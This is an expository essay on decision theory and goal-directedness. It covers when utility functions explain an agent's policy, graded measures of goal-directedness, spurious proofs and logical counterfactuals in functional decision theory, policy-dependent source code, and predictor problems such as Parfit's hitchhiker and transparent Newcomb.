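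A small theorem shows how strong this restriction can be. Suppose first that the three-state machine can stay or move on at each step, and that utility depends only on the state it ends in. If the machine is at A before its last step, it moves to B when it could have stayed, so B must be worth at least as much as A. By the same reasoning, C must be worth at least as much as B, and A at least as much as C. All three are therefore worth the same, so the machine maximises a utility function over final states only if that function is constant, and every policy maximises a constant function.

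The general version concerns an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps. The current state and action settle the next state, and only the state at the final time T has value in itself. The value of an earlier state is the best that the agent can still achieve from it:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over all states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state of the highest value. Suppose the agent could reach either X or Y from two different positions at the same time step, and it goes to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, each state must be worth at least as much as the other, so X and Y have equal value. The final states the agent would reach from X and from Y must then have equal utility too. If chains of these equalities link all the final states, only a constant utility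 function makes the policy optimal. Otherwise, some non-constant function does too.

Suppose an agent could reach any state from any other but never moves. In each state, it chooses that state over all the others, so all states must have equal utility. Similarly, if a policy comes within ε of the best achievable value, two states that it treats inconsistently can differ in value by at most ε.

The restriction also saves space. With 100 states and 50 steps, a policy has 5,000 entries, while a utility function over final states has 100 numbers, although it may leave some ties unbroken. But if utilities can also reward earlier steps, large enough rewards can make any policy optimal, and the utility function can again be just a wrapper around the policy. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent can't see which state it is in. It also assumes that the next state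 depends only on the current state and action, so nothing in the environment can depend on the policy as a whole.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The theorem gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

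To calculate MEG for a utility function U, one first lists the levels of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, one finds the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the agent except how well it pursues U. These policies form a set Q. MEG then compares the best predictor in Q with blind guessing:

MEG(π) = max over q in Q of E[ Σ ( log q(D | observations) − log 1/n ) ]

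The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average when the agent follows its actual policy π.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility function assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. The best predictor in Q also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing at random, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from reliably avoiding it.

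These scores can be read as savings in description length. If nothing is known about a mouse, recording its moves takes one bit per move. Knowing the mouse's goal and how reliably the mouse pursues it cuts this to about 0.72 bits on average, and to zero for the perfect mouse. But the calculation leaves out the length of the utility function itself.

That omission matters when U is unknown. MEG is then the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves, and a rich enough class contains the wrapper. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. They avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of the environment, and mention penalising complex utility functions as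 an alternative.

They tested the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent tries to reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top edge. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it up an extra square. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero, both for the environment's reward and for the best utility function over states that a small neural network could find. They then enlarged the goal from one square to four. An optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at that reward. The score with an unknown utility function stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those.

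The second experiment shows that the function that best predicts an agent can differ from the one it was optimising. A high score also does not show that the function is context-free, because the measure averages over only the situations the agent actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. They leave to future work how to distinguish goals that keep predicting behaviour after the situation changes from goals that fit only by coincidence.

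MEG also assumes a fixed environment. Its causal model specifies how every variable other than the agent's decisions depends on its immediate causes, and researchers must be able to run different policies in that environment. An event can depend on an action the agent takes, but not on the policy that produced that action.

### Charging for complexity

If we penalise long utility functions, they can still score anything, including actions, but a wrapper that simply encodes the policy as a utility function incurs a large penalty. One such penalty is a simplicity prior, which treats short descriptions as more probable than long ones. We can apply this prior to policies or to combinations of utility functions and beliefs, and the two choices may lead to different predictions.

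Suppose a man has always taken an umbrella when his barometer was low and never when it was high. Today the barometer is stuck on high, and rain is running down the window. The simplest policy that fits his record is to obey the barometer, so he would go out without an umbrella. But if we look for simple goals and beliefs, we'll probably conclude that he dislikes getting wet and can see the rain, and most of us would expect him to take the umbrella. Simple goals seem to predict people better than simple habits when a situation is unfamiliar and they have time to think. Someone who never lies is a harder case for this approach, because "never lie" is a short policy but is awkward to express as a preference for certain outcomes.

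On this approach, utility theory involves the empirical claim that a simple utility function tends to explain the behaviour of capable agents, even if their policies look complicated. That claim could be false, and the usual coherence arguments don't establish it.

How much the two priors differ depends on what the utility functions are allowed to score. If wrappers are allowed, every short policy has a utility function only slightly longer than itself. Conversely, every short combination of utilities and beliefs yields a policy whose description is longer only by the length of the maximising procedure. The priors then agree up to a constant factor. That factor could be large, since each extra bit halves a probability, but it doesn't grow with the complexity of the agent. The priors differ more if utility functions can score only results, as in the umbrella example.

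A more direct approach is to score an agent by K(π) − K(U), the number of bits by which its utility function is shorter than its policy. The wrapper scores roughly zero. The walker scores higher because its utility function leaves out everything about instruments and weather. But if we also subtract the length of the world-model, the inequality for K(π) implies that the score can't exceed K(M) + c, however sophisticated the agent is. The difference can be large only if we treat the world-model as given, or compare the whole description with the written-out table instead of with the shortest program for the policy.

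Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 measure of goal-directedness belongs to this family. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, say that her measure uses a simplicity prior over reward functions and that their own definition resembles a simplified version of hers. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a Bayesian test that also favours simple utility functions. It estimates the probability that a system is an "agent" pursuing a goal rather than a "device" with no goal, and allows for an agent that usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random.

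Xu and Rivera replace description length with a question about frequency: is the policy more typical of agents with goals than of policies in general? They compare three ways of drawing a policy at random:

- Pick any policy, with equal probability.
- Pick a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it.
- Do the same with a sparse reward function, which is close to zero almost everywhere.

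A policy's score is its probability under one of the goal-based methods divided by its probability under a less goal-based one.

Suppose the three-state machine has one move left and can stay or advance from each state, so there are eight possible policies. If we pick a policy at random, each has probability 1/8. If we instead give each state a random reward and let the machine choose the better of its two options, each of the six possible rankings of the states produces a different policy. Those six policies each have probability 1/6, so they score (1/6)/(1/8) = 4/3. Always advancing and always staying fit no ranking, so they score 0. If we give random rewards to moves instead of states, every policy again has probability 1/8 and scores 1, so the measure no longer distinguishes between them. Here too, the result depends on whether the agent's own actions can be rewarded.

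Calculating such probabilities directly is impractical in larger problems, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate them. They generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each, calculated optimal policies for half of them and used random policies for the other half. The most useful feature for distinguishing the two was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies with higher scores did so less often and tended to keep more states within reach. Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, and could distinguish models trained on feedback about one token from models trained on feedback about every token. This result is less relevant here because it detects a training method rather than a short utility function. The scores from the small environments don't cover an environment that depends on the policy, because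 the transition rules are fixed in advance and depend only on states and actions.

### When a goal determines the whole policy

If several policies tie for best under a utility function, the function doesn't fully describe any of them. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) work out when a goal picks out exactly one policy. They describe an agent purely by its external behaviour, as a "transducer". A transducer produces an output with certain probabilities, receives an input, and then becomes a new transducer whose behaviour may depend on both. They connect it to a "teleo-environment", an environment with a success condition. The probability of success at each step depends on the history of inputs and outputs, and a policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success.

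They prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the unique optimal policy for some teleo-environment. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because if an agent does best by choosing randomly between two outputs, it would do just as well by always choosing one of them. The other half of the proof resembles the wrapper, since it gives every deterministic policy, including the twitching robot's, a goal that makes it uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues therefore question whether any test could in principle separate agents from non-agents, as Orseau's aims to do. Many environments can also share the same unique optimal policy, and the theorem does not limit the length of the success condition.

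They also show that an optimal policy remains optimal after each step, though for an updated environment. The update takes account of the latest input and output and assumes that success has not yet occurred, even if it has. This assumption fits their definition of optimality because later actions can't improve the result once success has occurred, so the choice of action matters only if it hasn't.

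The link between determinism and unique optimality can fail when the agent has limited memory. McGregor and colleagues use the absent-minded driver, a game theory problem in which a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first exit always leads to failure, the second always leads to success, and driving past both gives a 1/4 chance of success. If the driver always exits, he fails, and if he never exits, he succeeds with probability 1/4. If he takes each exit with probability 1/3, he succeeds with probability (2/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 1/3. Every other memoryless policy does worse. Because a single rule governs his choice at both exits, he has to evaluate it for both at once. However, the outcome still depends only on what he does at each exit, whereas a predictor's response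 depends on what his rule would have him do elsewhere.

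## What it means to suppose that the algorithm had returned something else

A deterministic program has exactly one output for each input. If a functional agent's program returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. But to decide, the agent has to work out what would happen if the same program returned "two-box", and that output is logically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and the agent makes one for every option it considers and rejects.

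The agent doesn't yet know which options are impossible, so it could treat its own action as uncertain and ask what to expect given each option, but Soares and Fallenstein explain why this isn't enough. Suppose an agent is almost sure to take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays disrupted its hardware. Given that it takes the better action, its hardware is faulty, and it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. The better action can therefore look worse because of a fault that the action didn't cause.

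### The $5 and the $10

A small example shows how badly this can go. An agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its utility is the number of dollars it takes. It knows these rules and its own source code. Its program searches for proofs, in some standard system of arithmetic, of a pair of statements:

- If I take the $5, my utility is x.
- If I take the $10, my utility is y.

If it finds proofs of such a pair with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

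This can go wrong because in formal logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. If the agent in fact takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, my utility is 0" is a true statement. The agent can prove this statement, and will therefore act on it. A commenter under Jessica Taylor's forum post *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* gives a proof of this kind, which we can adapt to the two notes. Let G be the statement "if the system proves G, then if I take the $10, my utility is 0". Logicians have standard ways of constructing self-referential statements like this.

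1. Suppose the system proves G. It can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves G.
2. Together, these two results give a proof of "if I take the $10, my utility is 0".
3. The rules give a proof of "if I take the $5, my utility is 5". The agent now has a pair with x = 5 and y = 0, so it takes the $5.
4. Since the agent doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, my utility is 0" is true.
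5. Steps 1 to 4 establish that if the system proves G, then if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 0. This is G itself, so we have proved G.
6. We used only arithmetic, the rules and the agent's source code, so the system can follow the same steps. It therefore proves G, and by steps 2 and 3 the agent takes the $5.

The general result behind this is Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent's reasoning contains no false statements. The agent can also prove that taking the $10 would give it a utility of 10, and the two statements about the $10 are consistent because it never takes the $10. Researchers call the harmful proof spurious because it relies on the agent not taking the $10, when the question was what would happen if it did.

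Soares and Fallenstein describe proof-based updateless decision theory, a search that avoids the trap. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. With the two notes, it first looks for an action that provably yields 10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 yields 10, it would take the $5 and get 5, so its proof system would have proved something false, which a sound system never does. The agent therefore finds only a proof that taking the $10 yields 10, and it takes the $10.

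This protects an agent only when it evaluates its own options. Suppose that High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and that we use the same search to find the best policy for a program that always returns "Low". The system can prove that the program never returns "Med", so it can also prove that if the program returns "Med", the payoff is 3. The search may then choose Med, although High pays more. Soares and Fallenstein say this raises the question of what it would mean for such a program to choose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent too. Their search also has to determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do, and it can't handle chance because it needs a proof of a definite outcome.

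Another patch is the "chicken rule", which makes an agent do the opposite of anything it proves it will do. This blocks the spurious proof about the notes, but it fails in the Troll Bridge puzzle, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it due to a breakdown in the agent's own reasoning. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its reasoning had broken down, and in that case the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never crosses.

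Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who commented on Taylor's post, would replace these logical conditionals with conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A is usually defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so it is undefined when A has probability zero. Demski would instead treat conditional probabilities as basic. He claims that an agent similar to an evidential one could then avoid both the $5 error and Troll Bridge, but he doesn't prove it in the exchange.

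### Whether the supposition makes sense

Yudkowsky and Soares's agent edits a graph instead of searching for proofs. Several philosophers object that this hides the difficulty, because nobody has explained what else would change if a mathematical fact were different.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz published objections he had first raised as a journal referee for Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He compares their supposition that the algorithm returned something else to a proof by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts everything that follows, including absurdities. If we suppose in the same way that FDT returns "two-box", we can conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square.

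The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar difficulty in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he arrives at one with completely different laws of nature, because physics relies on arithmetic. That world might contain no atoms and nothing of value. Until someone specifies which impossible world to consider, he regards FDT as "a promissory note" and not yet a theory.

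The best reply is that the agent only has to edit a model, not imagine a whole world. Another commenter on Taylor's post uses the example of a broken vase. To work out whether the floor would be dry if the vase hadn't broken, you first delete "the vase is broken" and anything that implies it, then add "the vase is intact". Pearl's interventions work like this, and FDT's graph uses them. No contradiction follows as long as the edited model contains nothing that determines the function's real output.

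But somebody has to choose what to delete, and different choices can lead to different answers. The commenter treats this as design freedom. That may be fine for an engineer, but it is awkward for a theory of rational choice, since two equally rational agents could act differently only because they had edited their models differently.

Schwarz's second worry is that supposing the impossible output violates the ordinary rules of probability. Someone who supposes it presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the output is something else, yet she is not certain of that. Joyce's representation theorem assumes that supposing an act preserves the rules of probability, so Schwarz doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can use it.

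He points out a second mismatch, which arises in blackmail cases. If FDT recommended refusing to pay, the blackmailer would probably never make a threat, and the agent would have nothing to refuse. So if we suppose that FDT recommends an act, the agent may well not perform it. Schwarz says this also conflicts with the conditions of Joyce's theorem.

A defender can answer that anyone who is unsure about a difficult sum already violates the rules. As Soares and Fallenstein note, one can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program returns. People also use counterpossibles in practice. In one common test for prime numbers, a composite number passes a randomly chosen round at most a quarter of the time, so a number that passes many rounds is almost certainly prime. If the number is prime, it could not have been composite, but our confidence that it is prime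 still depends on how likely it would have been to pass if it were composite.

This example shows that some such reasoning is useful, but it doesn't help FDT much. We can restate the test without an impossible supposition, in terms of how often numbers drawn at random from a large set would pass, but nobody has found a similar restatement that works for FDT in general. The reply also doesn't make Joyce's theorem apply, because a reasoner who violates the rules of probability doesn't satisfy its assumptions, even if she has a good excuse. A functional agent can still use a utility function in its calculations, but we can't rely on the theorem to derive that function from its preferences.

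Schwarz also asks whether, when we suppose that FDT returns A in one problem, we may hold fixed what it returns in others. If not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. The version of FDT that selects a whole policy partly avoids this question, because it specifies every output of the agent's function at once, but the question remains for other people's algorithms. This version also accepts the consequence that Schwarz finds strange, since an updateless agent may do badly in one situation in order to do better in another.

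### When two algorithms count as the same

MacAskill also argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical machine is running. Suppose we have an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the foreign minus sign means what ours means, the second machine works out each sum and returns its negative. But if people in that country write negative numbers without a sign and positive numbers with one, the two machines compute the same thing in different notations.

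MacAskill thinks that only our interpretation determines which of these descriptions is correct. If so, whether a predictor ran your algorithm, and therefore how many boxes you should take, would depend on how we read her symbols. He adds that on most accounts of computation, one physical process can run many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match your algorithm under some interpretation, and you would then have to consider how the economy would have gone if you had chosen differently.

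A good reply to the calculator example is that the functional agent doesn't need to settle what the minus sign means. Anyone who knows what our calculator shows can work out what the foreign one shows by flipping the sign. Similarly, an agent can prove that a twin whose code uses a different notation will make the same choice, even before she knows what that choice is. But to read your decision off the economy, you would need a translation tailored to fit, and constructing it would take as much work as calculating the two results separately. We could therefore require the translation to be much simpler than the calculation it replaces.

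That requirement handles exact copies in unusual notations fairly well, but it doesn't settle how a rough model of you depends on your decision. MacAskill imagines a series of cases, each only slightly different from the last, that begins with a simple physical cause of both one-boxing and a full box and ends with a predictor who reasons about the agent. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two-boxing to recommending one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that such a small physical change could matter so much.

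If dependence comes in degrees, as with the imperfect copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the jump is less troubling, because the expected utilities change smoothly along the series. But this helps only if we can estimate how closely a merely similar algorithm would match the agent's.

The obvious method is to ask what you would expect on learning that your algorithm returns a particular action. This is updateless evidential decision theory, and it relies on correlations that FDT is supposed to ignore. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that your algorithm returns "one-box" is evidence that you don't have the gene, so this method would have you take one box. It would also have you give up smoking in the smoking problem.

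Counting only what the agent learns about other algorithms excludes the gene, but the same problem arises if an algorithm detects the gene. Suppose a device checks people for the gene, harms those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. Learning that your algorithm returns "smoke" is then evidence about what the device's algorithm returned, so under this rule you would abstain, even though your choice has no effect on the device. FDT needs a kind of dependence that excludes this device but includes a predictor who has only a rough model of you.

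Defenders of FDT can point out that causal decision theory isn't fully specified either. Soares and Fallenstein note that nobody knows how to draw a causal graph with a single variable for an agent's action when the agent is a mass of transistors, some of which may overheat. People reasoned about causes long before Pearl, so a theory can be useful before its foundations are finished. FDT's advice about exact copies is also clear enough to answer the charge that the theory has no content. Still, experiments can often settle disputes about causes, and FDT has no equivalent way to settle disputes about what would follow if an algorithm had returned something else.

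### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal agents also imagine something impossible, because such an agent imagines her body taking one box while her decision function still returns "two-box". Schwarz thinks instead that a causal decision theorist who considers taking one box imagines her decision function returning "one-box" as well.

Schwarz also questions why a functional agent has to suppose anything mathematically false. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. This is contingent, since there are possible agents who choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a functional agent is certain that she follows FDT and holds this fixed in every case she imagines. Schwarz found no argument for that assumption in their paper.

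This supposition avoids the problems of round squares and incoherent probabilities. It can also lead to different choices, as in one of Schwarz's examples. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he supposes that FDT recommends against having children, then his father probably had none and he doesn't exist, so as a functional agent he has children. If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who doesn't have children, he can hold his father's decision fixed and avoid the misery by staying childless.

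The same restriction is a disadvantage in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent considers only what her being a cooperative kind of person would cause, a predictor who had examined her character would respond to it, but her twin would not become cooperative. She would therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect against her twin, like the updateless causal agent that MacDermott and colleagues describe. If she instead treats her character as evidence about her twin's, she cooperates, but she must then also treat a taste for smoking as evidence about her genes. Schwarz defends causal decision theory, so defecting against the twin wouldn't trouble him. An advocate of FDT, however, would have to conclude that the contingent supposition doesn't reproduce the theory.

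### Running the environment with different policies

Another approach represents the environment as a program that takes a policy as its input and returns a utility. To evaluate a policy, we run the environment with it. We then choose the policy with the highest result:

best policy = argmax over π of Env(π)

Here π is a policy program and Env is the environment program. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Env runs π once for the agent and once for her twin, then returns $1,000,000 if π outputs "cooperate" and $1,000 if it outputs "defect". In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Env runs π to obtain the prediction, fills the boxes and runs π again to obtain the choice. It returns $1,000,000 for "one-box" and $1,000 for "two-box". In both problems we compare options by running Env with different policy programs, so we never have to imagine that a program returns something it doesn't.

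On this picture, a causal agent reasons as if she could overwrite the result of the second run after the first had finished. An accident could do this. Suppose an agent's policy is "one-box", but an unpredictable cosmic ray strikes the hardware at the last moment and makes her take both boxes. She leaves with $1,001,000. If she could depart from her policy in this way at will, taking both boxes would be right.

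The approach makes FDT look almost trivial, as long as somebody has already written the right environment program. Suppose both twins in fact cooperate. We could write the Prisoner's Dilemma as a program that runs the chosen policy for both players, or as one that runs it for the agent but keeps the twin's existing code.

| Policy | Policy runs for both players | Twin keeps her existing code |
|---|---|---|
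| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Defect | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Both programs correctly describe what happens when the agent follows her actual policy. They differ only for a policy she doesn't follow, so observing the two players couldn't tell us which to choose. Choosing the first program assumes that the twin's decision would change with the agent's. The approach therefore lets us express logical dependence very clearly once we know where it is, but doesn't help us find it.

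Taylor makes a related point about updateless decision theory. She thinks it makes sense in problems already divided into an agent and an environment, with a consequence specified for each policy. The hard case is an agent that is part of a deterministic physical world and can learn how that world works.

In this formulation, the utility function is part of the search over policies. It stays the same while we try each policy, and the policies needn't contain utilities of their own. For example, a policy could be a one-line program that always defects.

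### Letting the source code depend on the policy

Taylor's own proposals concern an agent of that hard kind. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is "A". It believes it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. If the robot really could have taken Y, there should be some possible world in which it did. But A would have to return Y in that world, and A returns X.

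One of Taylor's solutions is what she calls counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. She held this view until shortly before she wrote the post. The robot can reason about both actions as open possibilities, but only until it knows which one it will take. This view leaves the robot exposed to spurious proofs and makes other people's decisions hard to evaluate. An observer with a faster computer may already know that the robot will take X. For her, any statement beginning "if the robot takes Y" is trivially true, so she can't use such statements to judge whether the robot chose well.

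She came to prefer policy-dependent source code as the solution. No program can produce two different policies. If the robot had been disposed to take Y after reading that its code was "A", it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, perhaps "B", so it would never have read "A". On this view, the robot was wrong to hold its code fixed while imagining a different action, and that mistake produced the impossible world.

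Taylor's view deals with the problem of the $5 and the $10. The spurious proof used the agent's source code to show that the agent doesn't take the $10. An agent that accepts Taylor's view supposes that its code would be different if it took the $10, so the proof doesn't apply to the case it is considering. Taylor concludes that such an agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

This view gives an odd picture of time, because the code that the robot reads depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after reading it. We normally assume that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it has already done. Demski asked whether this only moves the contradiction elsewhere, since the programmers had reasons for writing A. Taylor replied that they would have written B, so something must have been different when they did, and so on back through time. The chain would end with an ordinary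 difference, such as in a random event or the initial conditions of the universe.

Demski also worried that an agent that disregarded everything it had worked out about logic would have no reason to trust its beliefs about which code produces which behaviour. Taylor's agent is updateless only about its observations, so it still uses whatever it has worked out about logic.

The proposal doesn't specify which other code the agent would have. One commenter suggested a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as a version of her idea that changes as little as possible, but warned that some ways of doing it, such as adding special cases to the code, are "stupid" and could be penalized in a problem like Troll Bridge. In the comments on another forum post, *USD1000 USD Prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, a reader who shared her doubts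 about logical counterfactuals called policy-dependent source code potentially promising but asked what would justify it. Taylor claims only that it has a better chance of becoming a finished theory, because it doesn't begin with a contradiction.

### Whether a different output implies a different utility function

The part of the exchange with Demski that bears most directly on utility functions concerns an agent that repeatedly chooses between a left path and a right path. We can suppose that left pays $10 and right pays $5. The agent takes its utility function to be U, which is higher the more often it turns left. It now considers turning right on the tenth turn. Taylor argues that, in the case it is imagining, one of three things must be true:

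- (a) Turning right maximises U.
- (b) The agent maximises some other utility function.
- (c) The agent doesn't maximise any utility function.

If we hold the agent's program fixed as "maximise U" and suppose that it returns "right", we have to accept (a). Taylor considers this the strangest of the three. It is much easier to imagine an agent that wants something else, or one that isn't a maximiser, than to imagine that taking $5 is the best way to get money when $10 is available.

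Her argument depends on distinguishing the function an agent uses to evaluate its options from the function that describes its behaviour, which Taylor defines as "a rationalization of a coherent policy". People call both of these the agent's utility function. An agent that hasn't finished deciding has an idea of what its utility function is, but its actions may prove that idea wrong. It can therefore use U to evaluate turning right while accepting that, if it did turn right, U would not describe its behaviour.

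If a utility function is allowed to score the agent's own actions, the wrapper rules out (c), and the other function in (b) might only restate the policy.

Taylor adds that agents with simple utility functions and agents with complex ones probably come from different processes. Each additional strange exception an agent makes strengthens the evidence that it came from a process that produces complex utility functions. A utility function that favours turning left on every turn but one is more complex than one that always favours turning left, because it must also specify the exception. Specifying one arbitrary turn among the first 1,024 takes ten bits, in addition to the instruction to treat it differently. A second arbitrary exception takes about ten more.

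This creates a difficulty for FDT, whose agents ask which output of "this very function" would be best. Under (a), the function is the same but mathematics has to be different. Option (b) avoids changing mathematics by giving the agent different goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares, in their treatment of the smoking problem, represent agents with different goals as running different functions. An agent that imagines (b) is therefore no longer imagining a different output of the function it actually runs. If U is both a fixed part of the algorithm and a correct description of everything the algorithm does, the agent can't consistently imagine itself choosing anything that U ranks as worse.

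The conflict arises only in the imagined cases. The agent's actual policy may be to turn left every time, and a short utility function can describe that policy. Causal decision theory has the same problem. On Schwarz's account, a causal agent who imagines taking one box imagines an agent whose decision function returns "one-box", and her own utilities combined with causal decision theory don't describe that agent. But the problem matters more in practice for a functional agent, because copies and predictors may respond to whatever else she changes in the imagined case.

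### Enticing worlds

Taylor made this argument in reply to Demski, who objected that policy-dependent source code would lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent has learned over many turns that left pays $10 and right pays $5. To consider turning right, it has to imagine having code that would turn right despite that experience. The most plausible world containing such code might be very unlike ours. Perhaps choices between $5 and $10 are rare there, and turning right usually pays $100. The agent might then turn right because of what is true in that world.

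Demski developed this into a story about "exception" selves. The Nth exception self turns right if it has had at least N turns and has turned right on no more than 1/N of them. Suppose the worlds that produce such programs vary widely, and 10% of them are much better than anything the agent could achieve in the real world. We should then expect about one of the first ten exception selves to live in such a world. If the ten worlds are independent, the chance that at least one is that good is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

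Suppose the tenth self is the lucky one. Whenever the real agent has turned right no more than a tenth of the time, it notices that the lucky self would turn right again. If it turned left, it would have to conclude that it isn't the lucky self. So it turns right until its share of right turns rises above a tenth, and then goes back to turning left. For the sake of a world it doesn't live in, it never learns to turn left more than about 90% of the time, and it earns about $9.50 per turn instead of $10.

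Demski acknowledged that he was being loose about how such an agent would reason, which was reasonable because Taylor hadn't specified a decision procedure. Taylor replied that worlds in which the agent has different goals, or isn't a maximiser, may be strange in a way that causes problems, but are unlikely to be nearly as strange as a world in which turning right maximises U. This doesn't answer the objection, because a world can be consistent and still be irrelevant to the choice between two paths. Demski found her approach more plausible after hearing the argument, but still expected it to run into the problem he had described.

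The agent in his story resembles the evidential agent who gives up smoking. It turns right because that would be good news about the world it lives in, but the news doesn't make the path any better. Taylor herself compared her proposal to the smoking problem and expected it to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory.

One way to avoid the enticing worlds is to change the agent's code while keeping the payoffs fixed. Turning right then pays $5 whichever self the agent imagines being, so the temptation disappears. But we then have to choose by hand what to hold fixed, as with the broken vase, and this gives up some of the consistency that made Taylor's proposal attractive.

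The objection doesn't affect her distinction between the two kinds of utility function, because that distinction doesn't depend on any view about which world to imagine. It also doesn't affect her claim about complexity, at least for an observer. Someone who has watched the agent turn left nine times and then sees it turn right has some reason to think that its goals are more complicated than they looked, or that it isn't maximising anything. But unless somebody else's behaviour depends on how simple the agent's goals are, this gives the agent itself no reason to turn left, just as a taste for smoking is no reason to give it up.

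## Why single choices do not reveal the utility function

If an agent takes $5 when it could have taken $10, we can reasonably guess that it wants something other than money, provided that nobody else's behaviour depends on its policy. But when somebody has predicted the agent's choice, even an agent that wants only money may give some up, and an observer who sees only that choice will attribute the wrong utility function to it.

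### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a problem about a stranded hitchhiker. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He can't enforce the agreement, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. If he leaves her to die, she loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

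The driver takes her to the city if and only if he predicts that she will pay when they arrive. He has to predict what she will actually do there, because a driver who could detect only insincerity would also rescue someone who honestly expected to pay and then changed her mind at the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this complication by assuming that the agents know in the desert what they would do in the city.

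Causal and evidential agents would both refuse to pay in the city, because they would already be safe and paying would gain them nothing. They know this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

A functional agent asks what her decision function should return when she finds herself in the city. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike. Her expected losses are:

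- Pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990.
- Refuse: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

She therefore pays, and would pay at any accuracy above about 0.50025. But she is already out of danger when she reaches the cash machine, so paying gains her nothing more.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher with a similar problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Box A contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave box A behind when it sees that both boxes are full.

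The forum post *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* (2022) points out that the agent has four policies instead of two because she can see the contents. She can take one box or both when box B is full, and one or both when it is empty. The predictor's rule differs in other versions of the problem. The table compares the agent's expected winnings under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule and two variations, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

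| If B is full, take | If B is empty, take | Predictor fills B if she expects one-boxing when B is full | ... when B is empty | ... in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | Both | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| B only | B only | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Both | Both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Both | B only | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |

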